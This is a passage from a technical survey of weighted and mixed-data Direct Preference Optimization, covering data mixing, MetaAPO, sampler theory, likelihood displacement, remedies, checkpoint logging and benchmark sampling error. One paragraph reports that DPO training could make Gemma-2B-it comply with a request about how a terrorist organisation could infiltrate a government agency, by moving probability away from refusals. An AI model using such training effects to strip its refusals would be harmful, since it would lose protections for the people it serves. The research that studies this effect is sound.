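$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. The rejected responses drop out of the leading term because a policy that pushes down its own samples, each as often as it writes them, gets no net push in any direction.

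To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and varied one response in the pair at a time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 before training, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
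|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Degrading the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9 points, although its average reward score changed more (by 5.3 units, compared with 4.0 for the chosen response).

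Improving the chosen responses also widens the score gap within a pair, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. With the gap held near 3.5 units, increasing the average chosen score by 2.2 units raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 units raised the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses alone reached 35.8%. DPO with the same chosen responses reached 37.6% with fresh rejected responses and between 33.6% and 36.5% with old ones, so some old rejected responses gave worse results than using none.

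### Good chosen responses, probable rejected ones

In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, nearly all of WPO's benefit came from weighting by the rejected response's probability. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' result, but they varied a response's quality, as scored by a reward model, whereas WPO's weights depend on its conformity to the current policy. The model's own habitual mistakes, for example, have high conformity despite their low quality, and the opposite is true of a polished answer from a stronger model.

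This also explains why weighting by the chosen response's probability could do worse than no weighting. Suppose half the chosen responses come from a strong model, with a reward of 2 and an average token log-probability of −1.2, and half are familiar text with a reward of 0 and an average token log-probability of −0.5. The length-normalised weights are 0.30 and 0.61, so the weighted average reward of the chosen responses falls from 1 to 0.66. Pan and colleagues found this kind of drop in chosen quality the most harmful.

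Pan and colleagues did not measure how probable their old rejected responses were under the policy. Other models wrote many of them, so rejected responses at every quality level may have been improbable. If so, the experiment could not have detected the effect that Zhou and colleagues found. Both results therefore suggest pairing the best available chosen response, whoever wrote it, with a rejected response that the current model might produce.

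### Mixing in the model's own responses

For 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the best. According to their algorithm, the new response becomes the chosen response if it outscores the old chosen response, and otherwise replaces the rejected response.

| Old chosen responses | No fresh responses | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
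| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Lower quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Adding a small share of fresh responses raised the score by almost five points with good data and by much less with poor data. The gain in the lower row may be overstated, because its starting figure matches the run with low-quality chosen responses, while its reward score matches the medium-quality set, which started from 26.7%. The published score statistics are practically the same for the mixed and unmixed datasets, so we can't tell from them how often a fresh response became the chosen one. The gain of almost five points could come from better chosen responses, more probable rejected ones, or both.

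Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared data sources at equal numbers of pairs, taking half from the old dataset and half from the starting model. The length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback prompts were:

| Starting model | Old pairs | Model's own pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned only | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |

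Neither source alone had a clear lead on average, and the mixture beat both, but the results varied by task. The Llama model did better with its own pairs on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but worse on creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). These figures are rough because each category contains only a small share of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. The pattern is plausible, because a model can often find the right answer to a maths problem within several attempts, while its attempts at a story tend to resemble one another.

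How the two kinds of responses are mixed may also matter, as may the order in which they are used. *AIR* (2025) compared four ways of building four pairs per prompt. Pairing one response from the model with each of four external ones scored 1.38 points higher on its benchmarks than using purely external pairs, and 2.56 points higher than using purely self-generated pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* divides training into an early stage, when other models' responses improve the model more, and a later stage, when its own responses do. For Llama 3, however, the model's own pairs were better from the start.

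### How MetaAPO decides where to sample

A fixed share of fresh responses spends the same effort on prompts the model has mastered as on those it has not. MetaAPO, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, learns where new responses are worth generating. After a first round of ordinary DPO on the old pairs, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute $\ell_{\text{old}} = \log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ for each old pair. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so it is close to zero when the policy orders the pair correctly by a wide margin.
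2. Feed that number to a small network, the meta-learner, which has one hidden layer of 100 units and returns a weight $w$ between zero and one.
3. With probability $1-w$, sample eight new responses to the prompt. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair.
4. Train the policy on $w$ times the old pair's loss plus $1-w$ times the new pair's loss. Leave out old pairs that received no new partner.
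5. After every eight batches, freeze the policy and adjust the meta-learner to increase the average of $w\,\ell_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{new}}$.

The last step lowers $w$ for the kinds of old pairs whose new counterparts score higher. For example, if the policy has a margin of −1 on an old pair and 1 on the new one, the scores are −1.31 and −0.31, so the update moves weight to the new pair.

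This weight depends on how well the policy orders a pair. A policy can correctly order two responses that it would never write, so the weight is neither an importance ratio nor a measure of conformity. The weight also acts twice, first in deciding whether a pair enters training and then in the loss. If $w$ stays the same between the two, the expected weights are as follows.

| $w$ | Chance of new responses | Expected weight, old pair | Expected weight, new pair |
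|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

An old pair that the meta-learner rates highly therefore gets very little further training. This is sensible because the initial DPO round has already used all the old pairs. In a run with a different reward model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 50.4% to 38.4% when Yang and colleagues put the omitted pairs back at full weight.

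The main experiments used UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval 2, so the win rates are not comparable with those above. Online DPO here means sampling new pairs for every prompt and training only on those pairs. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
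|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on old pairs | 25.2% | 28.9% | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| PPO | 40.5% | 40.8% | 44.3% | 55.1% |
| MetaAPO | 43.2% | 43.9% | 47.7% | 58.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO comes from having new responses at all. MetaAPO's lead over online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 3.2 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen, and with 805 prompts the Qwen lead is too small to mean much. The results don't include a measure of spread across seeds.

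The ablations on Llama separate the choice of prompts from the weighting of losses:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts with new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MetaAPO | 43.2% | 43.9% | 58% |
| Random half of the prompts | 38.5% | 37.3% | 50% |
| Prompts below a fixed score | 42.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| All prompts | 42.0% | 40.2% | 100% |
| Equal weights on old and new losses | 37.7% | 39.2% | 67% |
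| Fixed formula instead of the meta-learner | 40.5% | 38.3% | 61% |

Using equal weights lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.5 points, the largest drop on that benchmark. This is some of the better evidence that weights matter, though these weights compare an old pair with a new one for the same prompt and don't imitate a target policy. Choosing prompts with a fixed threshold worked almost as well as using the meta-learner on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard.

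The method annotates 58% of the prompts, while online DPO annotates all of them, hence the reported 42% saving in annotation. A reward model supplied the annotations, so the method saves computing time rather than human labour. Ordinary DPO on the old pairs needs no new annotation.

### What the theory of samplers assumes

Once a team decides to generate, it must choose which policy writes each response. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compare samplers by how fast gradient descent reduces the error in the reward gaps that DPO learns. In their model there is a finite set of responses, each with its own score and a true reward between zero and one. Training starts at the reference policy, follows the exact gradient and uses a particular learning rate. Their upper bounds on the error after $T$ steps are:

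| Sampler | Bound | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over responses | $0.588^T$ | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mixture guided by true rewards | $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | 0.50 | 0.008 | $5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Mixture guided by the current policy | $0.611^{2^T-1}$ | 0.61 | 0.03 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

The mixtures combine uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is probably good and the other probably bad. They work because the logistic curve is flatter where reward gaps are large. A pair with gap $g$ corrects its error at a rate proportional to

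$$\sigma'(g) = \frac{1}{2 + e^g + e^{-g}},$$

and the reward-guided mixture samples pairs in proportion to the denominator, which cancels the difference. A pair with a gap of 1 comes up 1.27 times as often as a pair of equals.

With exact gradients, though, the sampler affects the loss only by weighting each pair. Applying the same weights to uniformly sampled pairs would give identical updates, so the theorem supports reweighting as much as generation. It also doesn't explain why a model's own pairs might work better than old ones, because Shi and colleagues map both DPO on the reference policy's pairs and on-policy DPO to the uniform sampler. With noisy gradients, they guarantee only that the mixtures reduce the error to about 14 times the noise level, if the noise is small.

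Their practical version combines ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs in which one response comes from an exaggerated form of that policy and the other from a blend of that policy and the reference. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF prompts, its win rate was 80.7%, against 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO, but the same reward model was used to label the pairs and to judge the results. When Li and Khashabi ran the method on UltraFeedback, it scored 17.3% with Tulu 3 and 27.8% with Llama, in both cases below the simple half-and-half mixture.

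### A team with 60,000 old pairs

Suppose a team wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs and has 60,000 preference pairs written by other models. Yang and colleagues' timings, on a dataset of about this size, give an idea of how long each option would take. The times for weighting and for the 10% mixture are estimates based on their training time of 58 minutes and sampling time of 337 minutes.

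| Option | New responses | New pairs to label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the old pairs | 0 | 0 | about 1 hour |
| Fresh responses for 10% of prompts | 48,000 | 6,000 | about 1.5 hours |
| MetaAPO | about 280,000 | about 35,000 | 3.1 hours |
| Fresh pairs for every prompt | 480,000 | 60,000 | 6.6 hours |

At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, computing for even the last option costs about $160. Paying people to label the new pairs, at an assumed $1 each, would add $60,000, or $6,000 for the 10% mixture. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether the team has a reward model it trusts. The team can train one on the old pairs, as RSO does before labelling self-sampled responses, but that model's mistakes would then affect both the selection and the labels.

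Reweighting old pairs is the sensible option when a team has neither a trustworthy reward model nor the budget to pay people to label new pairs. It also suits a dataset whose chosen responses are better than anything the model can write, provided those responses are not given low weights because the model is unlikely to generate them. The team can expect a gain of a few points at most, in line with WPO's gains on old pairs.

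Generating every pair afresh makes sense when the chosen responses in the old pairs are poor, or when the model will mostly do mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. For a general assistant with good old data, mixing old and new pairs has the best support, from Pan and colleagues, Li and Khashabi, and the large gains Zhou and colleagues saw with hybrid data.

A small pilot can settle much of this choice. The team samples eight responses to each of 500 prompts, which takes about three minutes at the speed above, and compares the best of each eight with the old chosen response. If the fresh response usually wins, generating more will raise the quality of the chosen side. If it usually loses, the team should keep the old chosen responses, and the fresh ones are more useful as rejected responses for a tenth of the prompts. Someone should read a few dozen comparisons first,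 because a reward model that prefers the wrong responses would make either plan look good.

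## Checking whether preferred responses become more likely

DPO can lower its loss by making the preference labels more likely under the model, while the chosen responses become less likely. Many people mean this when they say that DPO departs from maximum likelihood.

Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −100. With $\beta = 0.1$, all three outcomes below give a margin $\Delta_\theta$ of 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

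| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise | −70 | −90 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −110 |
| Both fall | −110 | −130 |

In the last row, the gap between the log-probabilities has grown by 20, but the chosen response is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less probable than before. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three routes in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, and their DPO run with Mistral 7B was an example of the last.

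When a preferred response loses probability, the danger is that similar responses lose it too. Losing the exact text does no harm, since a text with a log-probability of −100 would almost never appear anyway. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which gave likelihood displacement its usual name, found that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training could make it comply by moving probability away from refusals.

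*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this effect, and *ACPO* (2026) also found it in models that handle both images and text. In those models, the chosen response's implicit reward rose at first but declined markedly after step 1,000.

### How a chosen response loses probability

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy model that picks each word independently of the others. For example, the vocabulary could be "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, with "very good" as the chosen response and "very bad" as the rejected one. Training raises the score of "good" by some amount $t$ and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The score of "very" doesn't change because the word occurs in both responses.

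| $t$ | "very good" (chosen) | "very bad" (rejected) | "good good" (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 44% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90% |

The chosen response gains probability at first, then loses it to a response outside the preference data. Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any chosen response, as long as it gives essentially none to the rejected responses. The proof assumes that no two pairs share a response and that the model can set each response's probability freely. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a solution but does not change the solution itself.

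However, some decline is normal. In the four-response example from the start, the optimal policy gives C and D only 40% of their reference probability, and noisy labels sometimes make one of them the chosen response. In 36% of pairs of different responses from the reference policy, the optimal policy makes the chosen response less probable. Even with perfect training, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is −0.09.

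There is a general reason for this. If the reference policy wrote the responses, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which can never be positive. Any change to the policy lowers the log-probability of its old responses on average, so a slightly falling chosen curve is no cause for alarm. A fall of 10 is another matter.

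### What a positive weight can change

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. In this notation, the update from one weighted pair is $w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,(s_w - s_l)$, as in the earlier discussion of a single pass. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

$$\eta\,w\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - s_w\cdot s_l\big).$$

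Everything in front of the bracket is positive. The chosen response therefore falls whenever $s_w\cdot s_l$ exceeds $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$, and no positive weight can reverse that. (AdamW rescales each parameter's step, which can change the bracket, but for a given state of the optimiser the pair's weight still only multiplies its gradient.)

The bracket is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. This fits the finding in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement comes from pairs with similar responses. The paper scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Filtering out the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

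Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The changes below omit the common factor $\eta\beta\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$.

| Update | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Weight 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Weight 10 | −6 | −24 |
| Chosen gradient doubled, rejected unchanged | +0.4 | −0.8 |

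Only the last update stops the chosen response's probability from falling and makes it rise, by treating the two responses differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues use this idea in reward calibration, which adjusts the balance between the two gradients during training. In this example, any ratio between 1.6 and 2.5 keeps the chosen response's probability from falling and the rejected one's from rising. Token weights can also change the balance, so the argument does not cover TIS-DPO, where chosen tokens can have much more weight than rejected ones.

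Pair weights still matter, because a response's probability depends on every pair in the batch. Suppose a pair's own update lowers the log-probability of its chosen response by 0.6, while the other pairs raise it by 0.5. The net change is a loss of 0.1, but halving that pair's weight would make it a gain of 0.2. This may be part of why WPO's weighting by the rejected response helped. Improbable tokens tend to have large gradients, so pairs with improbable rejected responses are the most likely to lower the probability of their chosen responses, and WPO gives those pairs less weight.

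Weights also determine how soon a pair stops counting. For the pair that went from −100 and −100 to −110 and −130, with 200 tokens in each response, the methods differ enormously:

| Method | Weight relative to the start | Weight × $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.12 |
| WPO, length-normalised | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| IS-DPO | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $5\times10^{-19}$ |

WPO barely slows the decline in the chosen response's log-probability. IS-DPO would probably have stopped it earlier. If the rejected response's log-probability falls three times as fast as the chosen one's, the pair's weight drops below 1% once the chosen response has lost 1.15 nats. The pair then has almost no further effect on the chosen response, so it doesn't reverse the loss.

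The same limit applies to wrongly labelled pairs. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a problem with three responses in which the starting policy is already the best available, but its good response is rare in the data. With a probability of at least 10%, noise in the labels makes DPO lose more than 0.1 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A small weight would slow the damage. Their method instead moves the label towards a value at which the pair's gradient vanishes. Combined with a new objective, it beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing the labels.

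### Measurements under weighted training

The KL measurements of Nguyen and colleagues are the most direct evidence, but they are mixed. IS-DPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at $\beta = 0.01$ but not at $\beta = 0.1$. The falling average ratio behind their early-stopping explanation could come from displacement or from only the rejected responses becoming less likely.

The main results that Zhou and colleagues report for WPO are win rates and MT-Bench scores, not chosen-response probabilities or KL divergence. They also plot the distribution of weights, but for outputs sampled from the policy, so the plot doesn't show how training affects the chosen responses. Liu, Bai and colleagues summarise TIS-DPO by its results on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and they visualise the estimated token weights. None of these results shows that weighting makes chosen responses more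 probable than ordinary DPO does. The gains in win rate could still be real, because a model can write better answers while the chosen responses in the dataset become less likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. For Mistral 7B, the average log-ratio was −0.30 per token, so the log-probability of a 200-token response fell by about 59. About two thirds of the net decline came from 4.9% of the tokens, whose log-ratios averaged −4.1. For OLMo 7B, 1.8% of the tokens account for a similar share. Full stops and line breaks are common among these tokens. A response's total log-probability can therefore fall sharply because of a few tokens, while most of the text remains about as likely as before.

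### Remedies that change the objective

Im and colleagues' remedy, which Apple lists under the title *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, adds a penalty when the two responses' combined probability changes. With $\bar\pi$ for a length-normalised probability, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

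The N-DPO paper argues that the model's partition function should stay at one and that DPO has no term to keep it there. But a softmax model's probabilities always sum to one, so it is more accurate to say that DPO does not constrain the total probability of the two responses in a pair. N-DPO also length-normalises the log-ratios in the DPO loss.

The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show that keeping up the probability of the chosen response is not enough on its own. DPO+SFT does this by adding ordinary fine-tuning on that response, and DPOP does it by penalising a fall in its probability.

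| Model | DPO | N-DPO | DPO+SFT | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 15.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

N-DPO also raised Llama's average over seven general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.0 points from the starting model, whereas DPO lowered it by 3.3. The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 20% for Llama on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain calculated from the length-controlled scores above is 15%.

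The penalty probably does not account for most of the improvement. In a separate ablation on Llama, length normalisation alone scored 28.5% and the full method scored 29.4%. The difference may be small because the penalty is weak. If the responses in the opening example have 200 tokens each, their combined length-normalised probability falls from 1.21 to 1.10. With the settings used for Mistral, the penalty then pushes the chosen response up only about 2% as hard as the preference term does, though its share grows as the margin widens.

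N-DPO does not always reduce displacement. Under N-DPO, Llama's chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood, but the average token log-ratio fell further than under DPO for Mistral (−0.48 against −0.30) and OLMo (−0.38 against −0.16). The N-DPO runs used about three times DPO's learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. N-DPO still won more comparisons than DPO on both models, which is a good reason not to treat chosen-response probability as a measure of quality.

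Fisch and colleagues replace the binary label with a target from a reward model. Their distillation loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1)+\beta\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_2)\Big)^2.$$

DPO can always reduce its loss by widening a correctly ordered pair's margin, but the distillation loss sets a finite target for that margin. If the reward gap is 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios should differ by 20. All three outcomes in the opening table meet that target exactly, so distillation limits how far the log-ratios move apart but doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely. A second version adds a penalty on $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which discourages the policy from assigning low probability to responses that the reference model would write.

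They tested these methods on TL;DR summaries, varying how often the longer summary won in the training labels. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, contrary to the judge's preference for longer ones, every distilled version beat DPO. The best version used five reward models trained on data with different length biases, which requires knowing what the bias is. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation gave no benefit over the distilled versions, so the finite target seems to have mattered more. Without an artificial bias, the distilled versions had almost no advantage over DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the five-model version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

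*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, which trains several small adapters for one shared frozen model, each on a separate part of the dataset. When generating text, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to each token and rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

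Suppose each response is a single token. One adapter gives a chosen response 5%, an unseen response U 90% and another unseen response V 5%, while a second adapter gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. PEPO takes the lower of the two probabilities for each response, which is always 5% here, and rescales them, so each response gets a third. This removes probability that only one adapter had moved to an unseen response. If both adapters had given U 90% and the other two responses 5% each, U would have kept its 90%, so PEPO cannot correct an error that all the adapters share.

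Barla and colleagues prove, for finite sets of prompts and responses, that PEPO's data requirement depends on how well the data cover a good policy rather than every possible policy. PEPO doesn't need the sampling policy's probabilities, which makes it suitable for UltraFeedback. In the paper's experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. With Llama 3.1 8B, at each method's best epoch, the win rate was 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χ-PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. The runs used a single seed, and choosing the best epoch by test score inflates every method's result. The paper reports win rates but not chosen-response probabilities, so PEPO's effect on displacement is unknown. PEPO also has to run every adapter for each token it generates.

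### What to log at each checkpoint

Set aside a few hundred preference pairs that training never uses, and a few hundred prompts for generating new responses. Then record the following at every checkpoint, for the held-out pairs and for a fixed sample of training pairs:

- the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, as totals and per token, along with the lowest token log-ratio in each response
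- the margin and the unweighted DPO loss
- the mean weight, the effective sample size as a share of the pairs, and the shares of weights at the cap and below 1% of their starting value
- the share of the accumulated $w\,\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ that belongs to the top 10% of training pairs
- the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses newly sampled from the current policy, which estimates the KL divergence from the reference
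- a win rate on the generation prompts.

It also helps to sample one response per prompt from the reference policy before training and track the log-ratios of those responses too. These log-ratios show how much of the decline in the chosen responses' log-ratios comes from the policy changing at all.

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with unweighted DPO on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and summed $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ for each pair over training. The top 10% of pairs held 11% to 12% of the total after one epoch, about 40% after two and 44% to 52% after three. Against this baseline, a 40% share is ordinary in the third epoch but suspicious in the first, where it must come from the pair weights.

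| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen steady, rejected falling, many pairs contributing | Normal preference learning | Continue while the win rate improves |
| Chosen and rejected both falling, KL divergence rising | Drift away from the data | Read new samples, especially refusals, and compare an earlier checkpoint |
| All curves flat, most weights below 1% of their start | Vanishing weights | Compare with ordinary DPO stopped at a similar KL divergence |
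| Effective sample size falling, top tenth's share well above the baseline | A few dominant pairs | Read those pairs, then lower the cap or flatten the weights |
| Response totals falling, typical token unchanged | A few outlier tokens | Check whether they are punctuation, line breaks or end-of-text markers |

Healthy training and vanishing weights can both keep the likelihood of the chosen responses flat, so a flat curve alone doesn't show which is happening. Under IS-DPO, drift makes the weights vanish almost immediately, but under WPO it can continue for a long time while the weights look healthy.

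The loss is a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest DPO evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and that later checkpoints with a higher loss could be better. The log-ratios and weights can help explain why a run went wrong, but the choice of checkpoint should be based on responses the model has written.

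## Testing whether a gain in win rate comes from the weights

Most of the evidence for weighted DPO is win rates, which can rise for reasons unrelated to which pairs get more weight. The judge may prefer longer answers, the gain may be sampling noise, or the weights may only have changed the size of the training steps.

### How the benchmarks score a model

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use a language model as the judge. In the usual set-up, which *ComPO* (2025) describes, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-4-0314. On MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer on its own. AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions come from five subsets, including Self-Instruct and Vicuna-Bench, according to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026).

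AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimating the win rate at equal length. This correction can change which method ranks first. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), DPO with Llama 3 8B had a higher raw win rate than SimPO (39.5% against 37.7%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (41.8% against 44.0%). DPO's answers were about 8% longer.

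The basic Arena-Hard score has no such correction, and *RePO* (2025) warns that longer outputs may score higher on it. Yang and colleagues also report a style-controlled version. With Llama 3.1 8B, sampling new pairs for every prompt raised the basic score by 9.1 points over DPO on old pairs, but raised the style-controlled score by only 1.2. MetaAPO, their method for mixing old and new pairs, raised the basic score by 15.0 points and the style-controlled score by 9.9.

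MT-Bench separates such models poorly. In the same experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary DPO had the highest MT-Bench score (7.83), ahead of MetaAPO (7.78), although MetaAPO led by 10.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of training method. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge on two versions of Arena-Hard to re-evaluate the models trained from base Llama 3 8B that the SimPO study had released. Every preference-trained model it tested scored below the fine-tuned model that preference training had started from, although preference training had appeared to help on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a model trained on them may partly learn the preferences of the GPT-4 family, which includes the usual judge.

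In 2026, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can still distinguish between research models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the size most papers on weighting use, but they are of little use for frontier models. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, already reaches a length-controlled win rate of 73% with SimPO, so a current frontier model should win nearly every comparison with opponents from 2023.

### The sampling error of 805 prompts

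If a model wins a share $p$ of comparisons on $n$ prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 points at a win rate of 25% and 1.8 points at 50%. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports slightly smaller values, from 1.25 to 1.47 points. They are smaller because AlpacaEval 2's judge can give a partial preference, which varies less than an all-or-nothing verdict.

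A comparison of two training methods depends on the prompts where their outcomes differ. Suppose the weighted model wins on $b$ prompts where the DPO model loses, and loses on $c$ prompts where the DPO model wins. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

For example, let DPO win on 230 of the 805 prompts and the weighted model on 270, a gap of 5.0 points.

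| Prompts with different outcomes | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.6 points | 1.9 to 8.0 |
| 300 | 2.1 points | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| 346 (expected if the models' outcomes were unrelated) | 2.3 points | 0.5 to 9.5 |

When outcomes differ on a fifth of the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.4 points at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point gap with the same reliability would take about 15,700 prompts. The gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points that Zhou and colleagues report for WPO on old pairs are therefore close to the smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect, and IS-DPO's half-point gain is far below it. Publishing the outcome for each prompt would let readers compute the paired error.

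Arena-Hard has similar limits. *AlphaPO* reports a score of 34.1% for DPO with Llama 3 8B, with a 95% interval from 31.5% to 35.9%, which includes SimPO's 32.8%.

### WPO in other researchers' hands

Ackermann and colleagues reran WPO on summaries and chatbot responses, and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* tested it on models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. In the speech experiments, the chosen response was either a real recording or the output of a stronger speech system, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected response came from the model being trained. The experiments measured word error rate on two test sets, counting the words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

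| Model and data | Tuning and seeds | DPO | WPO | Advantage of WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries (Ackermann) | Length-normalised weights, three seeds | 43.7% wins | 47.0% wins | +3.3 |
| Pythia and Qwen 2.5, all six comparisons (Ackermann) | Length-normalised weights, mostly one seed | – | – | +0.1 on average, three wins and three losses |
| CosyVoice, real speech | β = 0.1 for both | 4.59% and 6.33% errors | 4.81% and 6.58% | −0.22 and −0.25 |
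| CosyVoice, real speech | β = 0.01 for both | 29.78% and 63.02% | 25.57% and 49.08% | +4.21 and +13.94 |
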